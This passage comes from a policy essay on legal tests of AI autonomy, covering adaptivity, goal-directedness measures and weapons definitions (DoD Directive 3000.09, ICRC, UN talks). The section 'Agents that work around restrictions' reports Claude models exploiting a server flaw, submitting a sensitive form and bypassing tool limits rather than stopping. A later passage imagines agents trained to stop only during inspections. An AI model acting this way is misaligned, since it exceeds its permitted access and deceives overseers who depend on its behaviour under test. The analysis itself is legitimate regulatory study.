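Saved memories are probably the most important gap for agents. They can last for months and affect every later decision, but a rule written with retraining in mind may or may not cover them. A regulator could deal with this by asking whether the system's behaviour has changed since approval, wherever the change is stored.

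Companies that build products on someone else's model face a problem when the provider updates it. Under the FDA's 2026 paper, the maker of the finished device would have to evaluate the device, even though another company may control the model. Covington notes that the FDA asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Without such measures, a diagnostic chatbot may change after a hospital has approved it.

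A rule limited to systems that change themselves would also be easy to evade. The robot's maker could collect data from every warehouse, retrain the software at headquarters each night and have an engineer press a button to release the new version. The stopping distance would shrink just as before, but the maker could argue that the robot did not evolve by itself.

### Frozen systems and re-testing

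The main objection to adaptivity as a test of autonomy is that a system can act on its own or do serious harm without learning. The military drone can choose and strike targets even if its software never changes. A purchasing agent with frozen weights and no memory could empty the company's account on its first day. Robodebt's averaging formula and MCAS both caused harm without learning anything. A scope test based on adaptivity would exclude all four but include a phone keyboard that learns its owner's favourite words.

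Supporters can reply that adaptivity should trigger re-testing, not define autonomy. This fits the existing rules better. Under both the FDA's change control plans and Buchan's reading of Article 36, a system already subject to review needs another review if it has changed enough.

As a trigger for re-testing, adaptivity has an advantage over output nondeterminism. A firm can avoid a nondeterminism test by fixing a random seed, which makes nobody safer. But if a firm avoids re-testing by stopping its system from learning, the system stays the one the inspector approved, so there is no longer a reason to re-test it.

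But a frozen system may also need re-testing if its surroundings change. Software that reads scans accurately may do worse when the hospital buys a different scanner. As Article 36 notes, the ICRC recommends that states revisit a weapon's review when new evidence emerges after deployment. That advice makes sense whether or not the weapon has learned anything. A duty to re-test should therefore also apply when a system moves to new conditions or begins to produce unexpected errors.

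Such a duty still depends on some other rule that requires the first test. The FDA can review a new version of a scan reader because the software's medical purpose already makes it a regulated device. The company's purchasing agent may never have needed comparable approval, so even extensive learning may not trigger a review.

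## The case for goal-directedness

The company's purchasing agent could run on software that never changes, with no randomness, and still work out for itself how to buy the supplies. Someone who thinks autonomy is choosing how to reach a goal would call the agent autonomous for that reason alone.

### Composing and selecting courses of action

The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, stated this view in words that other bodies have since borrowed. By its definition, an autonomous system can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in order to reach its goals, and it does so by drawing on what it knows and understands about its surroundings, its own condition and the circumstances. The Board calls a system automated if prescriptive rules govern it and permit no deviation. It also concedes that no machine or person is strictly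 autonomous, so it sometimes refers to autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems.

Canada's defence department uses almost the same definition, which the country's Library of Parliament traces to the Board. Neither text is as demanding as the UK's former requirement that a system understand "higher-level intent". But both mention understanding, so Taddeo and Blanchard's objection to the British wording may apply to them too. A court could avoid the problem by interpreting the word to require only a map and an estimate of the machine's own position.

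The important word is "compose", which here means putting together a series of moves that nobody wrote down. A programmable thermostat only selects between on and off, and a person wrote both options and the rule for choosing. A delivery drone composes when it finds its usual route blocked and plans another, even if it would plan the same detour every time. The military drone with the deterministic planner therefore counts as autonomous if its planner builds its own lines of attack, although a test of variable output would exempt it.

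An ordinary navigation app seems to qualify too, because it assembles possible routes and picks the quickest. The Board appears to accept this, since it recognises both "autonomy in motion", which covers robots and vehicles, and "autonomy at rest", which exists only in software and includes planning and advisory programs. Such a broad definition is harmless in a study of what the armed forces should buy, but it would be awkward in a statute.

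Robotics draws a similar line based on when decisions are made. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that automation can cope with variation, but its designers usually anticipate that variation and build in the responses. An autonomous robot meets situations that nobody could list in advance, so it has to make decisions while operating. Their example of automation is a welding robot that corrects its movements from sensor readings as it works, so nobody prescribes its exact motor commands. It still counts as automated because engineers have arranged the whole factory so that nothing surprising happens. The robot's output can therefore differ from one weld to the next without making the robot autonomous.

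### Goals and autonomy on separate scales

Researchers who study AI agents often treat the pursuit of goals and autonomy as different properties. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
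- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the topic. In this scheme, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Chan and colleagues therefore call many factory robots highly autonomous but deny that they have agency, since they work only inside the factory and affect only the product. Gammelli and colleagues would call such a robot automated, so the two groups differ mainly in terminology.

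Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further and rate four properties separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, and it scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single goal pursued directly to goals that the system must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform. They rated four systems, including two language models that are now several generations old.

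| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same score for autonomy, but AlphaGo can only change the position on a board. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity and lower on autonomy. The ratings are judgements, and another assessor might move some of them by a point. But they suggest that a test of goal-directedness can't replace a test of human control or of how much harm a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same model can have a very different profile once someone connects it to new tools. The purchasing agent, for example, gained most of its power to do damage when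 it got access to the payment account.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use a distinction from earlier work by Miehling and colleagues that fits this agent well. Only the human user has goal autonomy, the freedom to decide what the system is for, while the agent has solution autonomy, the freedom to decide how to achieve that goal. Suppose the company tells its agent to cut spending on stationery by a fifth. The agent could find a cheaper seller, order less, cancel a contract early or send back unopened boxes that the staff were about to use. All four serve the goal, but the last would surprise a manager who had thought only about cheaper sellers.

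Reed and colleagues think agents act in unexpected ways because of this freedom. If they are right, France and NATO identified a real problem when they called autonomous systems potentially unpredictable, but a test of repeated runs checks for the wrong cause. A fixed random seed could make the agent return the boxes every time the company repeated the instruction under the same conditions, but it would not have helped the manager foresee that the agent might return them.

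Reed and colleagues are concerned that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. When an agent chooses the means, the model's developer or the company that adapted it has some of the knowledge needed to do this. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but have regulation recognise the other companies' contribution to the risk.

### Why pursuing a goal seldom requires chance

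A mathematical result about Markov decision processes separates goal-seeking from randomness more sharply than any of these definitions. A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the state may change, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. With discounting, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed factor.

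The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the available actions. The theorem is that every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has an optimal deterministic policy, meaning that no other policy yields a higher average total of discounted rewards from any starting state.

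Take a robot mower whose blade is either sharp or dull. With a sharp blade it can mow, which earns 12 points and dulls the blade, or wait, which earns nothing and leaves the blade sharp. With a dull blade it can mow badly, which earns 3 points and leaves the blade dull, or return to its base to sharpen the blade, which earns nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

Suppose the mower always mows when the blade is sharp and sharpens the blade when it is dull. Let S be the total value of starting with a sharp blade and D the total value of starting with a dull one. Then S = 12 + D/2 and D = S/2, so S is 16 and D is 8. No single change improves on this policy. Mowing once with the dull blade and then returning to the policy gives 3 + 8/2 = 7, which is less than 8. Waiting once with the sharp blade gives 16/2 = 8, which is less than 16. The next table compares this policy with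 two others that also mow whenever the blade is sharp.

| What the mower does when the blade is dull | Value from a sharp blade | Value from a dull blade |
|---|---|---|
| Always sharpens it | 16 | 8 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 15.6 | 7.2 |
| Always mows | 15 | 6 |

In general, choosing at random can't beat choosing the best option, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. A single coin toss between options worth 8 and 7 is worth 7.5. This remains true when the environment involves chance, for instance if the blade dulls only on stony ground. If two actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing by tossing a coin between them, but it never needs to.

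So an agent can pursue its goal as well as possible and still always do the same thing in the same state. In this setting, a law that defined autonomy by variable output could exempt the mower that plans best and cover one that chooses its moves at random.

The theorem assumes that nobody adjusts to the agent's policy. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, can still be exploited, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds, loses 25% and draws the rest. Only a player who chooses each option a third of the time, unpredictably, leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The patrol drone's route is random for the same reason.

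Chance can also help an agent that doesn't see the full state. For example, a vacuum cleaner without memory may bump into a wall and be unable to tell which end of a corridor it has reached. If it always turns left, it gets stuck at one end, but if it turns at random, it will eventually get out. With a little memory, it wouldn't need chance, because it could reverse the direction it last took.

A goal-directed system can use randomness to pursue its goal. But an observer who sees varying output can't tell whether the variation serves a goal or is noise.

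### Measuring how far behaviour serves a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure intended to detect the goal itself. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure compares two predictions of that behaviour, one assuming the system pursues a certain goal and the other assuming it picks actions completely at random.

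The calculation starts with a candidate goal. An agent might pursue this goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, which is where the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness" comes from. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how successful it is. They then choose the policy that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and work out how much better it predicts than pure chance does. For a single decision, the score is:

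score = average of [ln q(a) − ln(1/K)]

Here a is the action the system takes, q(a) is the probability the best-fitting policy gave that action, K is the number of available actions, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. One mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The same formula gives the other scores in the table.

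| Behaviour | Can its choice vary when the cheese is in the same place? | Score for reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | No | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Yes | 0.19 |
| Goes left or right at random | Yes | 0 |
| Always goes left | No | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | No | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy, which gives every action the same probability, scores zero for any goal. The deterministic mouse that always goes left also scores zero for the cheese, because it reaches the cheese only when the cheese happens to be on the left. A policy can therefore be deterministic without being directed at a given goal. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets a high score because consistent avoidance is also unlikely to be an accident, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give its score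 a negative sign.

They also tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the drop. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. On a test of variable output, its score would have risen instead.

The measure has a drawback: it depends only on behaviour, so it gives deliberate randomness the same score as randomness with no purpose. The best player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each option a third of the time and so scores zero. The tax agency's lottery also scores zero, if one treats each draw as a choice among equally likely returns, even though the agency runs it to deter cheating.

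### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some evidence that goal-directed systems are more dangerous, which the mathematics above does not show. It describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In most cases, it could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

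In these cases, a person had set the task, and the harm came from the way Claude found to continue, which the person had not approved. A regulator would have learned little about this from testing whether the output varied. If the model scores the workaround highest, switching off sampling makes it choose the workaround more reliably.

The evidence has limits, though. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The cases also can't show how often this behaviour occurs, or whether a system that selects its own means causes more harm than one that follows fixed rules. Anthropic thought that clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, which suggests that the instructions contributed as well as the agent. A person who had to approve each action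 might also have stopped several of them, so the cases support a rule about human involvement too.

They do give a reason to take the choice of means seriously as a source of risk. A rule-following program that meets a restriction usually reports an error and waits, whereas an agent with a goal may look for a way around it.

### Goals in a thermostat

Goals are easy to find in machines that nobody considers autonomous. One can say that a thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees, or that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The mathematical measure has the same problem. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and reaches the right temperature only if the heating is on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse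 that always finds the cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes its title from this objection.

Supporters can answer that a scope test need not cover every goal-directed system. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the thermostat would have at most minimal goal complexity, and a legislature could set the threshold above that level. The Board's definition excludes the thermostat because the device composes nothing.

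The thermostat and the purchasing agent also behave differently when their usual method fails. If the heater is unplugged, the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal. If the usual shop rejects the company's card, the purchasing agent may try another shop, ask the manager for a different card or look for a way to pay by invoice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions and watching how a system responds might separate real goals from apparent ones, though their measure doesn't yet do this.

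A deeper objection is that machines have no goals of their own. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. When the robots detect that a part is missing, they change the design and build a makeshift component from other parts instead of halting. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because they were executing a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning, and that the purpose came from the human who started the process.

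This may well be right about responsibility, which is Calderonio's subject, but it doesn't undermine the legal test. Reed and colleagues already assign the goal to the human and ask only who chooses the means. Whatever one calls the robots' behaviour, a safety inspector has good reason to treat the two factories differently, because the one that halts when a part is missing can build only the car in the blueprint, while the one that improvises can build a car that nobody has crash-tested.

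### Candidate goals and access to the system

To use the mathematical measure, an investigator must specify a goal, a list of possible goals, or a list of things the system might be trying to influence. A regulator that tests whether the purchasing agent aims at low prices may miss that the agent consistently favours one seller. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a system has no goal, because the investigator may have looked at the wrong variable. They also see little point in measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces. If the possible goals include a system's own actions, any deterministic program gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did.

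One of their theorems makes the search somewhat easier. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it must score at least as high for those steps as for the outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent can affect next year's profits only through the orders it places. Then a regulator who suspects that it is steering profits can examine the orders instead of waiting a year. This doesn't work if the agent can also affect profits in a way the regulator hasn't accounted for, such as by emailing the sales team.

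Even with the right list, a regulator would struggle to turn the score into a legal threshold. Scores add up over a series of decisions, so an agent that makes one perfect choice between two options scores 0.69, and one that makes ten such choices scores 6.9. A statute would have to fix the length of the task or divide the score by the number of decisions. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area on the cliff grid, the score for reaching it fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. An agent might therefore score low for emptying a badly protected account if almost any approach would have worked.

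Another obstacle is that the investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment to calculate the score, so records of past behaviour are not enough. For the purchasing agent, this would mean having a realistic copy of the shops, prices and payment system. The calculation may also be too demanding for large systems, and MacDermott and colleagues have tried it only on small examples. They present it as a tool for researchers and companies to track how goal-directed their systems are, and it seems better suited to that than to deciding who must comply with a law.

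A regulator could look at how a system receives its work instead of giving the system a score. Underspecification, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is fairly easy to check from documents. The instructions, the list of tools and the software around the model show whether the operator supplies a series of steps or only a result to achieve. A test of underspecification would therefore largely meet Sun and colleagues' demand for checkable elements. An inspector could then confirm the finding by blocking the system's usual route to the result in a test environment.

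The practical test may not distinguish an agent that stops and asks for help when it meets an obstacle from a program that has run out of rules, because the two behave much alike. Stopping is often the safest thing an agent can do, but a firm might escape regulation by training its agent to stop only during inspections. In such a case, regulators would have to rely more on the documents than on the test.

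Firms might also try to evade the rule on paper. A company could give its agent a manual of 40 steps and add a final line telling it to solve any other problem as it sees fit. An inspector who read only the first 40 steps would classify the agent as automated. To escape the rule honestly, the company would have to make the software follow only those steps, and it would lose the flexibility it bought an agent for. Firms would therefore have to give up more to avoid this rule than to avoid a test of variable output.

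Even if nobody evaded it, a rule based on goals alone would cover the wrong systems. It would include AlphaGo and the navigation app, which choose means with great skill but do little damage. It would leave out Robodebt, because the averaging formula did not choose means at all. A legislature could exclude AlphaGo and the app by adding a second condition, such as the power to spend money, use force or change records without a person in between. Robodebt would still be left out, since a system would have to meet both conditions.

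## Human involvement in weapons policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying the particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means carrying out the attack. A goal-based test might well call a missile autonomous if it works out its own route to a bunker, because it chooses its means, but the directive's test depends on who chose the bunker.

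The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, explains that the directive's definitions are based mainly on the operator's role in these two decisions rather than on the technology's sophistication. On this view, a weapon's autonomy depends on what it does without a person. Unlike NATO's definition and the former British one, the US definition does not refer to unpredictable behaviour.

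### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by an operator. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself towards the target in the final stage. Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

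Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a borderline example. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could continue after losing its radio link, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. These drones would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US directive because people had already chosen the target groups.

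An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but its operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US directive treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon. Phalanx, the ship's gun that Britain called "very highly automated", searches for, evaluates and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement, so it meets the American test for autonomy.

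| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Depends on the weapon | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and stop an attack | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

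The defensive exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or mines.

### Human judgment and senior review

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the 2023 text nor the earlier policy requires a person to approve every strike, though even senior officers have read the wording that way. Gregory Allen describes this confusion in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He quotes an army colonel who worked on defences against drones and believed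 that the policy required someone to authorise each engagement. Allen points out that the policy had no such rule and expressly exempted some of the weapons the colonel thought it banned.

The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon over an empty stretch of sea for one hour, knowing what its sensors look for, may have exercised enough judgment. The US government deliberately calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The requirement for appropriate judgment is a duty that applies to weapons already covered by the policy, and their class depends on the narrower question of who selects the target. The same flexibility would be a serious flaw in a test of which products a rule covers, because a manufacturer couldn't tell in advance whether its product was covered.

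Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the military fields it. Their first review includes checking that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or get further input from the operator. In the second review, they check test results, training, a legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

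Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through the review. He took this as proof of how demanding the review was. It might also mean that developers preferred to design weapons that didn't need it.

### Old software, new software and random software

The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, shows that the test depends little on modern AI. In autonomous mode, it circles an area for up to nine hours and compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it flies at the source and attacks without needing anyone's approval. Its manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon. As Allen notes, the directive's definitions don't mention machine learning, because ordinary software can also select and attack a target.

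Russia's V2U drone uses newer technology for the same two functions. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed it in February 2025. Just Security says it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. If those reports are right, the V2U and the Harpy belong in the same class, even though the Harpy is some three decades older.

Experts disagree on how autonomous the V2U is, partly because they use different standards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the drone "fully autonomous" but also says nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy. In the paper, complete autonomy means taking a goal, planning a route, navigating without GPS, finding the target and deciding how to strike it. The directive requires much less, so a drone that followed a fixed route but picked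 its own target on the way would qualify as autonomous.

Randomness does not affect a weapon's classification either. The military drone with a deterministic planner and a second drone that chooses at random among equally good lines of attack are both autonomous, because both pick targets that no operator has selected. If an operator selects a particular ship for each, both become semi-autonomous, even though the second may still fly a different path every time. In Allen's example, a Pentagon official wanted hypersonic weapons to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics", but that use has no bearing on whether they are autonomous.

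Learning matters only after a weapon has been assigned to a category. Allen worried that a model might need a new senior review every time it was retrained, which could make an already difficult process impossible. He proposed that reviewers approve the retraining procedure and specify which new features would need another review, much as the FDA approves planned changes to medical software. The 2023 directive requires new senior approval only if changes to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside what the officials approved, though smaller changes still need testing.

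### One drone in two classes

Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in swarms. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that when an Altius finds a possible target, an operator decides whether to attack. Tan concludes that the military runs what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

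This resembles the weakness of the test for variable output, where an engineer could change a system's status with one setting, but here the setting puts a person between the machine and the strike. The risk changes along with the classification if that person has the time and information to refuse. An operator with two seconds and a blurry picture may not change the risk much, and the approval step then becomes one of the "veneers" that Yew and colleagues expect from AI firms.

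The directive also limits what a developer can gain from the setting. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously, so a drone with both modes needs review even if its crew always approves strikes by hand. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it in a way that falls outside its exemption. But an intention is harder to check than a mode switch, and a drone whose software could strike without human approval might still count as semi-autonomous if the military does not intend to use it that way.

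Outsiders have even more difficulty establishing whether a person chose the target. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters with Turkish Kargu-2 drones that had no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. An inspector could test what such a drone is able to do, but investigators would need the operator's records or testimony to show that nobody had selected the target. Nondeterminism is easier for outsiders to demonstrate. A loan applicant, for example, can show that a bank's output varies by applying twice.

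### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons by function. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes its current definition, which covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". In 2015 the ICRC specified that attacking a target could mean intercepting, using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The definition does not depend on the technology that performs these functions. A weapon can use AI for navigation or surveillance without being autonomous, and the ICRC does not count software that only advises a human decision-maker as an autonomous weapon.

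The US directive excludes mines by name, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari, a professor of international law, would also exclude them, arguing that a mine typically makes no comparisons and applies no criteria to tell one target from another, so it reacts to whoever steps on it without selecting a target.

Unlike NATO, which includes unpredictability in its definition of autonomy, the ICRC treats it as a consequence of autonomy and warns that complex AI can make it worse.

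The best argument for drawing the line at target selection comes from the law of armed conflict. Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A soldier who selects a particular truck can check it before firing, but if the soldier tells a drone to find enemy trucks, nobody can check the one it will hit, because nobody knows yet which one that will be. The ICRC suggests that the user must complete the verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual truck and lasts until someone or something has identified it. Whichever is right, the problem begins when a person hands over the choice of truck, whether the drone is deterministic or random.

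"Select" is ambiguous, however. People compiled the Harpy's library of enemy radars, so they arguably took part in selecting every target it attacks. On that reading, very few weapons would select targets without human intervention. The US directive's glossary avoids this problem by counting a target as selected by a human only if an operator chose that individual target or a specific group of targets. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group.

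### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, so that it keeps up with advances in AI. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the latest known text is the January 2023 version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators may learn of a new version before the public does.

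The Pentagon has been reorganising its forces around such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

CSIS wants the revision to cover the software that directs weapons. Suppose a program at headquarters combines the video from hundreds of drones, decides which trucks to attack and sends the nearest drone to each. An official who reviewed one of the drones would see a machine that flies to the coordinates it receives, and would miss the program that chose the target. Bondar and Mande expect such software to do more of the work because people can't keep up. They estimate that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that one attack drone can currently take three to six people to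 operate.

They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. This keeps the existing test and applies it to more systems. But they also say that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. This much broader scope could include a program that only recommends targets to an analyst, and even one that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The first version is better because it still depends on whether a person makes the decision.

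The current text may already cover part of what CSIS wants. As Sari explains, military manuals usually define a weapon system as the weapon plus the components directly necessary for it to work. A program that picks trucks and the drones that strike them could therefore form one autonomous weapon system. But a supplier could still submit the drones for review as semi-autonomous weapons and describe the program as planning software. An explicit sentence about software would prevent this.

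Tan, by contrast, thinks the definitions need clearer boundaries more than a new scope, especially the definition of "specific target group". His example is a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a commander selected or choosing their own targets.

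The answer determines whether the swarm needs senior review, so developers have a reason to prefer the generous reading. The directive's glossary explicitly rules out general classes of target, whereas Tan only suspects that its examples rule out broad categories such as "any armoured vehicle". The glossary doesn't settle the case of the scattered tanks, because they were a specific group when the commander chose them. A time limit might help, or a rule that the drones must request approval again once the group breaks up.

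The two proposals overlap more than one would guess from their titles. Tan also wants the Pentagon to explain how it would classify AI agents that plan and carry out military operations, and warns that autonomy may come to lie in a network rather than in any single weapon. Clarifying "specific target group" would be useful even if the Pentagon adopted the whole CSIS proposal, because the question about the scattered tanks also arises with software that directs a swarm.

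### The UN talks

The UN's expert group has moved towards the same test, although its wording has changed repeatedly. Its July 2024 draft, which the campaign group Article 36 reproduces in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), matched the American definition almost word for word. Later drafts added "identify" to "select and engage". The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), also made clear that a weapon can be autonomous even if a human operator sets its target parameters, which rules out the argument that the Harpy's library takes it outside the definition.

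The group adopted its latest text by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Sari on EJIL:Talk!, quotes the new definition, which covers weapons and other equipment "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without a human operator intervening. The definition's criteria do not include random output, learning or AI.

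Sari objects to two parts of this wording, "operating together" and "capable." Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, though the group's chair thought it meant the same thing. The word "capable" could also bring in sensors and computers simply because they might contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review them under Article 36. CSIS wants the US to cover roughly these systems deliberately.

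The word "capable" also seems to remove the American distinction based on intended use. An Altius that can find and strike a target on its own would fall under the UN definition even if its crew approved every attack. This makes the definition harder to evade, but it also puts a drone with a careful operator in the same category as one with no operator.

Agreement on a definition has not led to a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a Peruvian diplomat proposed negotiations in October that would have led to a draft protocol by 2028. The review conference in November did not authorise treaty negotiations, because any of the convention's 128 member states could block a decision. According to Jurist, the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Campaigners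 counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group's new mandate covers 2027 and 2028.

### Whether the test should consider reliability

Critics can object that a test of human involvement ignores how well a weapon works. A drone that misidentifies one vehicle in 100 and a drone that misidentifies one in 10,000 are both autonomous. The test can even require less review for a more dangerous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon would make mistakes more often than either drone if its operators selected the wrong target one time in 50, but it wouldn't need senior review.

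Reliability was central to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which does not allow its model Claude to power fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. His objection would presumably weaken if the models became more reliable, but the weapons would still be autonomous under the directive.

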